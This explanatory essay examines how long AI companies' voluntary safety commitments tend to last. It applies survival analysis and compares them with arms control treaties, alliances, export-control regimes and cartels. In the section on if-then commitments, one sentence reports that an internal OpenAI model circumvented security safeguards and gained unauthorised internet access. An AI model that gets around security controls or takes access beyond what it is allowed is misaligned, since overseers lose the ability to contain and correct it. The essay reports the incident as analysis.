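# How Long AI Safety Commitments Are Likely to Last

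## What it means for a commitment to last, and how survival is measured

An AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to act, or not act, in a stated way to limit the harm its models could do. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the company can usually rewrite them. How long they are likely to last matters because governments, customers and rival developers plan around them. The AI record begins only in 2018, and most of the promises in it date from 2023 or later. Arms control treaties, cartels, environmental programmes and professional codes offer longer records of comparable promises. Comparing any of these requires first deciding what it means for a promise to end and how to count promises that have not ended yet.

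The most detailed AI promises are in safety frameworks, policies that set out the dangerous abilities companies test their models for and the safeguards those abilities trigger. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for releasing a model, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Outside the frameworks, companies have signed joint pledges with governments and ruled out particular uses of their technology, including some military ones. The newest promises concern speed. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that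 the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable successors.

### Text, compliance and protection

In the simplest sense, a promise lasts as long as its text stands. It can also last in the sense that the company keeps it, or that it still lowers the risk that prompted it. A promise can easily last in one sense but not another. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, released Grok 4 without a model card (a developer's report of a model's test results), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the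 case as a warning about their own method. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and took each text at face value, so a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through would score too high. A company may also score too low if it tightens its internal practice while simplifying the public document.

Compliance with a commitment is much harder to observe than its text. The leading laboratories define safety for themselves, judge their own performance against those definitions and decide what the test results mean. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds this circularity in every component of the voluntary commitments. A record without known breaches is therefore weak evidence that there were none, and breaches that are discovered may come to light months after they happened.

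A commitment can fail to provide protection even when its text is unchanged and the company fully complies. A company might set a threshold so high that a dangerous model passes beneath it, or hire an auditor with too little independence, and Stelling and colleagues concede that their criteria would miss both. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if rivals do not match them. A company that invokes the clause weakens its protection without breaking a promise. Commitments also do not bind developers who never made them. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky expected any given set of AI capabilities to become cheaper and easier to produce, which brings in more developers and makes universal adherence less likely. Even if one company kept its promise, that promise would then cover a shrinking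 share of the risk.

Most evidence on how long commitments last is about their written text, because texts are dated. The time a text stays in place probably overstates how long the protection lasts, though not always, since a company can drop a promise and keep the practice.

### What counts as the end

Five kinds of event can end a commitment:

- withdrawal, where the company retracts the promise altogether;
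- weakening, where the promise stays in place but requires less, as when "will" becomes "may";
- expiry, where a fixed term runs out;
- breach, where the company openly acts against a text that still stands;
- replacement by law, where a binding rule takes over the same subject.

Only some of these are failures. Anthropic's training delay has an end date, and if the company resumes in January it will have kept its word. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so their replacement by law would not be a failure.

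The measured lifetime of a commitment can depend heavily on which event counts as its end. xAI first issued its framework as a draft in February 2025. If a breach counts as the end, the framework lasted five months, until Grok 4 appeared without a model card in July. If weakening counts, it lasted six months, until a new version appeared in August. Stelling and colleagues found that the new version no longer contained a commitment to external testing of safeguards, and a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" had become a statement that xAI "may" do so. If only withdrawal counts, the framework had not ended, since METR still listed it in December 2025. One can also object that a draft is not yet a commitment, in which case the lifetime starts in August and the earlier events don't count.

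Weakening is the hardest outcome to measure, because companies also have good reasons to revise their commitments. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include terms on updating. A revision may correct a badly chosen threshold or quietly remove one that is expensive to meet. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened without a log of changes and reasons. A removed commitment counts as ended even if the company explains why, as Anthropic did at length when it removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

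*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) advises choosing an endpoint that nobody can misclassify, which is why death from any cause is a more reliable measure than death from a particular disease. The nearest equivalent for a safety commitment is full withdrawal. But companies have least reason to choose withdrawal when they can get the same result by changing the wording, so counting only withdrawals will make commitments look durable. Counting weakenings comes closer to what people want to know, but it depends more on the counter's judgement. Researchers should write down which rule they are using before they look at the dates.

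### Survival, hazard and half-life

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Let $T$ be the lifetime of a commitment. The survival function is the probability that the commitment is still in force after a time $t$:

$$S(t) = P(T > t).$$

The share of commitments still in force starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard, $h(t)$, is the rate at which commitments still in force at time $t$ are ending. This makes it the natural measure for judging how likely a commitment that has lasted two years is to last a third.

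Either quantity determines the other. In a short interval, the fall in $S$ equals the hazard times the share still in force, so $dS/dt = -h(t)\,S(t)$. Dividing by $S$ and integrating from zero gives

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

If the hazard is a constant $h$, this reduces to $S(t) = e^{-ht}$. The half-life is the time at which half of the commitments have ended. Setting $e^{-ht} = 1/2$ and taking logarithms gives $ht = \ln 2$, hence

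$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{h} \approx \frac{0.693}{h}.$$

A hazard of 0.2 a year thus means a half-life of about three and a half years, with a quarter of the commitments left after seven. (It also means an 18 per cent chance of ending within a year, slightly less than 20, because the rate applies to a dwindling group.)

Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but often wrong. Clark and colleagues describe 825 women with ovarian cancer, of whom 29 per cent survived five years. A constant hazard that fits this figure would have 22 per cent of them dying in the first year, but about a third did, because the hazard was highest early and then declined. For safety commitments, the hazard could rise or fall over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, which puts pressure on companies to weaken their commitments. If competition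 sharpens over time, the hazard should rise. But companies may soon drop the promises they made carelessly and keep the ones they meant, in which case the hazard among the surviving commitments would fall. Only data on old commitments can show which effect is larger, and few AI commitments are old.

### Counting promises that have not ended

One cannot simply average the lifetimes of commitments, usually because many are still in force when observation stops. Statisticians call this censoring. If a pledge made 24 months ago is still in force, its total lifetime is unknown but will exceed 24 months.

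Suppose six companies each make a pledge. Three of the pledges end, after 6, 12 and 30 months. The other three are still in force when last observed, at 12, 24 and 36 months. The average lifetime of the ended pledges is (6 + 12 + 30)/3 = 16 months, but this figure is misleading because it leaves out the pledges that held. Treating the last observation of the other three as their end raises the average to 20 months, which is still misleading because those pledges had not ended.

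The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses what each pledge can contribute for as long as someone was observing it. At each time $t_i$ at which a pledge ends, one counts the number $n_i$ still in force and under observation just before, and the number $d_i$ that end. The share that gets through is $1 - d_i/n_i$, and the estimate is the product of these shares:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

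| Month | In force just before | Ended | Share getting through | Estimate of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.33 |

By convention, the pledge last seen at 12 months still counts as under observation when the other one ends in that month. It leaves the calculation after month 12, and the pledge last seen at 24 months leaves after month 24, so only two remain at month 30. The survival estimate first drops below one half at that point, so the median lifetime is 30 months, nearly twice the naive average. If the hazard is assumed constant, three endings in 120 pledge-months of observation give a hazard of 0.025 a month and a half-life of about 28 months.

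Six pledges are very little evidence. The final step from 0.67 to 0.33 depends on a single company, and a standard 95 per cent interval around 0.33 runs from nearly 0 to about 0.8. Clark and colleagues warn that the right-hand end of a survival curve, which is the part of most interest for AI commitments, is often too uncertain to interpret.

The method also assumes that censoring carries no information about what would have happened next. In a drug trial, this assumption fails when patients leave because the treatment is making them ill. It fails here if companies tend to stop publishing reports when they have stopped complying. Treating those companies as censored then makes their commitments look more durable than they are.

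### Abandonment and replacement by law

A pledge that is replaced by a law can no longer be abandoned. Statisticians call replacement and abandonment competing risks, because a commitment can end in only one of these ways. Treating replaced pledges as censored, like pledges still in force when the study ends, therefore gives a misleading picture of abandonment. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) explain the problem in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, where the equivalent mistake is to treat a patient who died of another cause like one who is still alive and could yet develop the disease being studied.

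Their remedy is to estimate survival from all endings together and then, at each time when an ending of the relevant kind occurs, multiply the share still in force just before by the fraction that end that way. The sum of these products is the cumulative incidence. Suppose that, of the six pledges, a law replaced the one that ended at 12 months and companies abandoned the other two that ended. The probability of abandonment by month 30 is then 1 × 1/6 + 0.67 × 1/2 = 0.50. The probability of replacement is 0.83 × 1/5 = 0.17, and the remaining 0.33 are still in force. Treating the replaced pledge as censored would have put abandonment at 0.58. That figure estimates the share of pledges companies would have abandoned had no law intervened, but only if the replaced pledge was typical of the rest. It may not have been, because legislators may well prefer to write into law the promises that companies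 already find easy to keep.

Each way a commitment can end has its own hazard, and the total hazard is their sum. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes these hazards as momentary forces that draw a subject out of its initial state. If the hazard of abandonment is 0.2 a year and the hazard of replacement by legislation is 0.1, the half-life of a voluntary pledge is $\ln 2/0.3$, or 2.3 years. Without the prospect of legislation, it would be 3.5 years. A wave of new laws would therefore shorten the average life of voluntary pledges even if no company became less reliable.

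### Comparing one kind of promise with another

Several studies of treaties and cartels examine which features go with longer survival, and many of them use the Cox proportional hazards model. In this model, a feature $x$ multiplies a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$, which may have any shape, by a fixed factor: $h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$. The factor $e^{\beta}$ is called the hazard ratio. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an illustration, patients who received chemotherapy as well as radiotherapy had a hazard ratio of 0.58 for relapse. This means that, at any given time, those still free of relapse had a 42 per cent lower risk of it than relapse-free patients on radiotherapy alone. Similarly, a hazard ratio of 0.58 for treaties with inspections would mean that their risk of collapse at any given time was 42 per cent lower, which is different from lasting 42 per cent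 longer.

The weak point is the assumption that the ratio stays fixed over time. Inspections might matter a great deal in the first years of an agreement and hardly at all once the parties trust one another, and a single ratio would hide that change. In *Duration models and proportional hazards in political science*, Janet Box-Steffensmeier and Christopher Zorn warned that the model yields biased coefficients and weaker significance tests when an effect changes over time, and they recommended methods that let it vary. According to *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, this popular assumption seldom holds, even where a treatment has the same effect in every subgroup of patients.

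A finding that some feature of a pledge "stops mattering" after a few years needs careful interpretation, because the mix of surviving pledges changes over time. Imagine that half of all pledges are fragile, with a hazard of 1 a year, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.1, and that lacking an outside auditor doubles both hazards. At the start, pledges without an auditor end at twice the rate of the others. But the unaudited group also loses its fragile pledges sooner, so after one year the hazard among its survivors is only 26 per cent higher than in the audited group. After two years the gap is 9 per cent, although lacking an auditor still doubles the hazard for each individual pledge. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this built-in selection widely known in a 2010 commentary, which *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* re-examines.

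### Promises that wait for a condition

Many safety frameworks contain if-then commitments, which bind only once a stated condition is met. In Karnofsky's general form, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will, if necessary, delay deployment or development until they are. In his main example, the condition, or tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious novice through producing a weapon of mass destruction. A pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready, usually has the same structure.

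Karnofsky sees an advantage in promises to add safeguards once AI reaches a specified capability: people can agree on them while disagreeing about the future. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon get safeguards soon, while those who think such capabilities are remote expect to do little beyond running evaluations. But this also makes the early record hard to interpret. A company whose models have not come near the specified capability has had little reason to abandon its promise, so two or three years of survival may show only that the promise was easy to keep.

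An invented example shows how large the error can be. The hazard is 0.05 a year for the first three years, while the condition is remote, and 0.7 a year after that, when the condition is near. After three years, 86 per cent of the promises are still in force, and an observer extrapolating from that record would estimate a half-life of almost 14 years. But half the promises are gone after 3.8 years, about nine months into the period of pressure.

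The pressure on a company can begin before a model crosses a threshold, because safeguards take time to build and Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that a tripwire is close, to leave a margin for error. The company can also relieve this pressure without changing its promise to pause, since in most frameworks it sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results itself. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps like pausing development.

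When Karnofsky was writing in 2024, even the best models seemed far from the proposed tripwires. Lotz reports that by September 2026, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model circumvented security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Months of survival before such a change are not equal evidence of durability to months after it. A fair measure of how long an if-then commitment has lasted would start a separate count when its condition comes within reach. By that count, most of today's commitments are much younger than their publication dates suggest.

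## Arms control treaties and the wider treaty record

Governments have been making written promises to one another for much longer than AI companies have been making them to the public, and they usually record when an agreement was signed and when a party left it. The largest study of how long such promises last, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, covers 7,966 international agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. It tests whether an agreement's legal form predicts how long it stays in force.

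### Treaties and executive agreements

American presidents can bind the country by treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or by executive agreement, which does not. Most executive agreements rest on authority that Congress has granted in advance through ordinary legislation, and earlier counts found that only 5 to 6 per cent rested on the president's own powers. Both forms are equally binding under international law. Because the government makes similar promises in both forms, and treaties are much harder to get approved, comparing how long each lasts is a natural way to examine whether the approval procedure matters.

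Nyarko took the dates from *Treaties in Force*, an annual State Department list, and counted an agreement as ended once it dropped off the list. This rule leaves little room for judgement, but it doesn't distinguish agreements that expired on schedule from those that a government repudiated. The dates can also be slightly late. START I, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in December 2009, was still on the 2010 list.

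About 20 per cent of the agreements, roughly 1,600, ended during the study. Dividing that number by the 129,518 yearly observations gives a crude hazard of about 1.2 per cent a year. If the hazard stayed constant, the half-life would be 56 years, but this is an extrapolation because the study covers only three decades. The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average. Treating that as the typical lifetime would imply a hazard of about 14 per cent a year, which is eleven times too high because the average leaves out the four-fifths of agreements still in force.

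Nyarko then compared the two forms with a Cox model, adding controls in stages for the signing president, the subject (in 38 categories), the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate. Treaties made up only 5 per cent of the sample, but they had a significantly lower hazard in every version of the model. In the preferred version, a typical agreement from 1982 had a 0.15 probability of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and 0.5 if it was an executive agreement. Assuming a constant hazard over those thirty years, that is about 0.5 per cent a year for the treaty and 2.3 per cent for the executive agreement.

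Nyarko built the "typical" agreement from the most common value in each category, which produced a defence agreement with Mexico under President Reagan. Only 1 per cent of American defence agreements are treaties, so the 0.15 describes a kind of agreement the United States hardly ever signs. The relative gap between treaties and executive agreements is more reliable than either probability. Treaties still lasted longer in a deliberately harsh check, in which Nyarko assumed that the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements had no backing from Congress and left them out.

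### Why treaties last longer

Nyarko leans towards an explanation from the political scientist Lisa Martin. Winning over two-thirds of the Senate is difficult, so mainly presidents who intend to keep a promise will choose the treaty form, and partners can read that choice as a signal of resolve. If this is right, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should widen when the president has little support in the Senate. The gap barely widened, with the hazard for treaties 73 per cent lower than for executive agreements when support was weak and 69 per cent lower when it was strong (coefficients −1.315 and −1.171). Nyarko calls this evidence "merely preliminary" and points out that the difficulty of winning Senate approval barely varied over the period. The president's party held between 45 and 55 of the 100 Senate seats for most of the agreements, so a treaty always needed votes from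 the other side.

Presidents may instead choose the treaty form for promises that would have lasted anyway. Treaties make up 94 per cent of extradition agreements and are also common in taxation and judicial assistance, where governments seldom have a strong reason to withdraw. Controlling for subject reduces this problem, because the model then compares tax treaties with executive agreements on tax, but presidents also choose between the forms within a subject. Nyarko does not control for scheduled length, so a five-year executive agreement that expires on schedule looks less durable than an open-ended treaty, although neither government broke it.

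Nyarko also describes how the pattern could arise even if Senate approval took no effort. If presidents regularly used treaties for long-term promises, partners would come to expect this, and presidents would have a reason to continue so that partners kept believing them. The treaty form would then accurately indicate which promises were durable without making them more durable.

None of these explanations depends on treaties being harder to leave. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway had argued that they are easier to leave, because a president can withdraw from a treaty alone but generally needs Congress to leave an agreement that Congress approved. So the study is good evidence that an agreement's form predicts how long it lasts, but weak evidence that a demanding approval procedure would make a given promise last longer. If Martin is right, outsiders could learn something about an AI company's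 intentions from its willingness to go through such a procedure, but they would learn much less if every company were forced to.

### How military alliances end

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) covers 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989, and records how each one ended. It separates the types of endings that Nyarko had to group together.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average life in years |
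|---|---|---|
| It reached its agreed end | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| A member violated or abrogated it | 105 | 8.8 |
| The members renegotiated their main obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| Censored | 44 | |

Alliances that ended as agreed had the shortest lives, shorter even than those a member broke, so a short life is a poor sign of bad faith. Renegotiation is also ambiguous, because the new agreement was weaker than the old one in 39 of the 75 cases.

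Leeds and Savun wanted to explain the 180 early endings, meaning violations and renegotiations. They reasoned that both governments must have thought an alliance worthwhile when they signed it, so an early ending should result from something that had changed since. Most earlier studies had looked at conditions at the start or at recent changes, but Leeds and Savun compared conditions in each year with those at signature. They fitted one Cox model to all early endings and then separate models to violation and renegotiation, each time treating alliances that ended in another way as censored. This competing-risks design assumes that the risks are independent after accounting for the measured features.

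A change of more than 10 per cent in either member's share of world power raised the hazard of an alliance ending early by 88 per cent. A change in either member's political institutions, of at least two points on a scale of democracy or autocracy, raised it by 53 per cent. A large fall in outside threat raised it by 62 per cent, though this result loses statistical significance under a different definition of "large". A new alliance with an outside state had the biggest effect, raising the hazard by 226 per cent. Leeds and Savun suspect that this figure is misleading, because some governments look for a new ally when they already want to leave the old one.

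The coefficients in the separate models imply that a shift in power raised the hazard of violation by about 154 per cent and a change in institutions raised it by about 76 per cent, while neither had a clear effect on renegotiation. When circumstances became unfavourable to an alliance, governments apparently tended to break it rather than renegotiate it. A new regime does not always break its predecessor's commitments. The Soviet government repudiated all of Russia's alliances in 1917, but in 1991 the Russian government promised to honour all the Soviet Union's agreements.

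Alliances that also covered cooperation on other subjects, such as trade, had a 62 per cent lower hazard of violation. A fixed term raised the hazard of renegotiation by 168 per cent but left the hazard of violation almost unchanged, which suggests that a planned review date gives governments an orderly way to revise their promises. Unexpectedly, close military coordination in peacetime doubled the hazard of violation. Leeds and Savun have no firm explanation for this but mention a 1980 plan to merge the Syrian and Libyan armed forces, which soon failed over how to carry it out.

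Leeds and Savun found that ratification made no significant difference to whether alliances were violated. This seems to conflict with Nyarko, and the small sample does not fully explain the difference. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 57 per cent lower hazard of violation to a 48 per cent higher one, which allows for a sizeable benefit but excludes the reduction of around 70 per cent in Nyarko's split samples. However, Nyarko's endings include agreements that simply lapsed, which Leeds and Savun do not count as violations. If governments ratify the agreements they expect to need for a long time, ratified agreements will lapse less often without being any harder to break. The alliance results fit that explanation better than the idea that ratification itself protects an agreement.

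The models cover 3,878 alliance-years and at most 180 early endings, which gives a crude hazard of between 4 and 5 per cent a year and a half-life of roughly 15 years. This hazard is more than three times the rate for American agreements, even though it leaves out scheduled endings. Alliances may also be the better comparison for if-then commitments by AI companies. A promise to defend an ally is relatively easy to keep until a war starts, when keeping it can become ruinous, while most of the agreements in *Treaties in Force* never put either party in that position.

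### The ABM, INF and New START treaties

American and Soviet negotiators faced a problem closer to that of rival AI developers, because each side wanted to limit a dangerous technology without falling behind. Two US-Soviet treaties and a later US-Russian one show how such limits end.

| Treaty | In force | Terms of exit | Verification | From first dispute to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | 1972–2002 | No end date; six months' notice | Satellites and other national means | 19 years |
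| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 1988–2019 | No end date; six months' notice | National means, plus on-site inspections until 2001 | About 5 years |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Ten years, with up to five more by agreement; three months' notice | National means, on-site inspections and data exchanges | About 3 years |

All three treaties let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party had to explain its decision in its withdrawal notice, but no outside body had to agree. In practice, this did very little to stop a government that wanted to leave.

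The ABM Treaty restricted each country's missile defences, at first to its capital and one missile field. Both sides feared that a strong defence would push the other into building more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty had a standing commission to consider disputes, and there were many. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile shield in space, which critics said would violate the treaty if it worked. The United States accused the Soviet Union of building a prohibited radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty stayed in force through both disputes. In 1997 the American and Russian presidents tried to update it by distinguishing defences against shorter-range missiles from those against long-range ones. Russia ratified the change in 2000, but the United States never submitted it to the Senate.

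President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001 and completed it the following June. He said that the treaty limited the country's ability to defend itself against terrorists and "rogue states" such as Iran and North Korea, according to Masters and Baumgartner's Council on Foreign Relations timeline, *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*. His stated reason was therefore a threat from outside the treaty rather than a Russian breach. The final dispute lasted about five years if counted from the failed update of 1997.

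The INF Treaty went further and abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections were the most intrusive they had yet accepted, but the right to inspect lapsed in 2001, after thirteen years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. After years of argument, the Trump administration suspended American participation in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August.

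The official reason was Russian cheating. But the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of agreements prepared for the US Congress, also describes a broader view in that administration that arms control restricted American flexibility too much and other countries' capabilities too little. Even full Russian compliance would not have resolved that complaint, because China, which had never joined the treaty, was deploying missiles of the same class.

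New START capped long-range warheads and launchers. The United States and Russia agreed to the full five-year extension only days before the treaty's ten-year term was due to end in February 2021. Two years later, President Putin announced that Russia was "suspending participation". Russia stopped taking part in inspections, data exchanges and consultative meetings, but said that it would observe the numerical limits for the life of the treaty. The State Department called the move "legally invalid", because the treaty has no provision for suspension, and then withheld its own data. Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice, but suspension removed most of the verification with fewer consequences for Russia than a formal exit.

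In September 2023 the United States proposed talks on what should follow New START, and Russia declined in December. Putin later ruled out talks while the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" through military aid to Ukraine. In January 2025 President Trump spoke in favour of talks on reductions, and Putin signalled some openness. New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries, nevertheless expired in February 2026. Masters and Baumgartner write that its expiry has raised the prospect of another arms race.

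New START's expiry broke no promise. Its text lasted fifteen years, but its verification lasted only twelve. The gap was longer for the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, which members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990 and which led to the removal or destruction of more than 50,000 pieces of military equipment. Russia suspended its participation and stopped accepting inspections in 2007, but did not withdraw until 2023. The United States kept sharing its own data with Russia until 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service. Measured from signature, the treaty lasted 17 years if one counts to Russia's suspension and 33 if one counts to its withdrawal. In the 16 years between, the other parties learned little through the treaty about the largest army it covered.

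In each of these cases, the break came under a different leader from the one who had signed. Senate approval did not prevent this, since Bush and Trump could both withdraw without a vote. Even if Martin's signal works, it shows only the intentions of the president who sends it. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which never went to the Senate as a treaty, even sooner. The Trump administration withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although experts agreed that Iran had complied.

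Less ambitious arrangements have sometimes done better. After the suspension of New START, both countries said they would keep notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty, but it still shaped both arsenals because the two sides largely kept to its limits. In 1992 Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on American nuclear tests while the government negotiated a worldwide ban. The Senate rejected the resulting treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Yet by 2025 every president since had said that the United States would keep to the moratorium.

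### Studies of arms control design

Very few studies have tested statistically whether the design of an arms control agreement affects what happens to it. Sarah Kreps carried out the first, on how an agreement's precision, the strength of its obligations and the powers it delegates affect its chances of entering into force. Of the 48 agreements in her dataset, all proposed since 1945, only 29 took effect. A study that tracks agreements only after they enter into force therefore misses the most common early failure, which is never taking effect. Andrew Reddie then studied compliance and found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the toughest inspections. He found no significant difference between agreements with two parties and those with many.

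Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), summarises both studies and is the only one of the three to deal directly with longevity. It records which of four features each of Kreps's 29 agreements has: a body for settling disputes, a verification regime, a nuclear-armed member and a mechanism for transferring technology. An agreement counts as "long" if it lasted more than 24 years. Budlong used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features shared by cases with the same outcome. Almost all the long-lived agreements fitted a simple pattern in which, surprisingly, a lack of verification went with a longer life. Budlong suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification, because too much can infringe on sovereignty or generate disputes over technicalities.

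The data cannot support this finding, because the outcome measures when an agreement began rather than whether it failed. Seven agreements count as short-lived, and an appendix to the thesis shows that all seven took effect in 1997 or later. Budlong was writing in 2021, so none could have lasted more than 24 years by then. One of the seven, the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of South-East Asia, had the same four features as its Latin American counterpart, which counts as long-lived because it is three decades older.

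Older treaties have the opposite problem, because Budlong treats a treaty as still in force if a later agreement replaced it. SALT I, a five-year freeze on missile launchers from 1972, counts as long-lived, and so does START I, which expired after 15 years. The ABM and INF treaties also count as long-lived because they lasted about three decades before collapsing. The coding therefore contains no agreement that took effect and then ended within 24 years. If the method handled censoring properly, the seven young agreements would count as survivors so far, and there would be no early failures for verification to explain. Budlong discusses several of these weaknesses, warns against reading the result as causal, and recommends a hazard model for future work.

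### Export controls without inspectors

Two voluntary groups provide better evidence that agreements can last without verification. Countries that sold nuclear equipment formed the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s to coordinate their export rules. Members keep common lists of goods that they will export only under safeguards against military use, but neither group has a system for checking that they comply. By 2021, according to Budlong, the groups had existed for 47 and 46 years respectively, longer than any of the three treaties in the table above.

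The Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles, began in 1987 with seven countries and has grown to 35. It cannot verify that members follow its guidelines or punish those that don't. Analysts credit it with slowing missile development in Brazil and India and with ending programmes in South Africa and Hungary. The regime has continued even though some members have exported missile technology, including Russia to Iran and the United Kingdom to the United Arab Emirates.

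These groups require less of their members than an arms reduction treaty does. Members limit what they sell but give up none of their own weapons, and each government makes the final decision on its own exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has covered conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996, permits "undercutting", where one member approves a sale that another has refused. For certain dual-use goods, the approving member must report the sale within 60 days. A government that disagrees with a rule can often make an exception for itself instead of leaving the group. Members also share an interest in keeping dangerous technology away from outsiders, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were each limiting their main rival.

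That difference makes it risky to compare verified and unverified agreements by how long they last. Governments tend to insist on inspections where they distrust each other and have most to lose from cheating, which is also where an agreement is most likely to fail. Agreements with inspections can also last a long time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires its non-nuclear members to accept international inspections. It has 191 parties, and only North Korea has withdrawn.

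A treaty without verification can also stay in force for decades while some members secretly break it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 member states, has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975 but has no independent means of verification. In 2024 the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea, which both remain parties to the convention, had offensive biological weapons programmes.

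## Price-fixing cartels

A price-fixing cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to charge more, or sell less, than they would in open competition. It resembles joint restraint among AI developers more closely than a treaty does, because the parties are rival firms and each can win customers by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. No court will enforce the agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of the research, notes that almost all such agreements are now illegal in the United States and the European Union. Where they used to be legal, members generally assumed that nobody would enforce the contract. Many cartels have still lasted for years.

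### Why rivals hold back

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels are unstable because every member is tempted to cut its price in secret. Later theorists showed that firms can resist the temptation if they expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose $n$ identical firms share a monopoly profit of $\Pi$ in each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns almost all of $\Pi$, but only until they notice and retaliate by competing, which reduces everyone's profit to zero. Let $\delta$ be the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period, so that a patient firm has a $\delta$ close to 1. If the others notice after one period, keeping the agreement pays when

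$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)}\ge \Pi,$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 1-1/n$. Two firms need a $\delta$ of at least 0.5, and five firms need 0.8. Slow detection makes restraint harder. If cheating goes unnoticed for $k$ periods, the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 1-1/n$, so five firms that take two periods to notice need a $\delta$ of 0.89.

The risk of entry by new rivals has the same effect on a cartel as impatience. If newcomers have a probability $q$ of wiping out the cartel's profits in each period, each firm discounts the future by $\delta(1-q)$ instead of $\delta$. Five firms with a $\delta$ of 0.85 can sustain a cartel when entry is impossible, but not when $q$ is 0.1.

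In this model, an agreement that satisfies the condition lasts until circumstances change, much as Leeds and Savun reasoned about alliances. For instance, a member may run into financial trouble and have little future profit left to protect. An AI developer that expected its next model to decide the AI race would be in a similar position.

The model also depends on restraint being profitable. A cartel member that cheats risks its share of the monopoly profit, but safety restraint usually costs a company money through testing, security and delayed releases. Rivals that retaliated by dropping their own safeguards would also save money, so the threat of retaliation would deter only a company that cared about the harm itself or feared that customers and governments would punish the whole industry for an accident. Cartels therefore have a reason to last that safety pledges often lack. Anthropic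 cited its competitors when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in 2026. Safety pledges have an advantage too, because governments mostly welcome them but prosecute cartels.

### How international cartels ended

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 cartels with members from more than one country, all found guilty in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels had seven members on average, and most sold intermediate goods such as chemicals. The study measured each cartel's duration from the first known agreement between any two members until the members gave up trying to collude. Even the participants can be unsure when a cartel ended. Members of the organic peroxides cartel later disagreed about whether tensions around 1992 had ended one cartel and begun another, or had only interrupted the first.

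| What ended the cartel | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust: investigation of another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| Antitrust: customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Antitrust: other sources, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| Natural: a member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Natural: cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Natural: growth of outside producers | 7 | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

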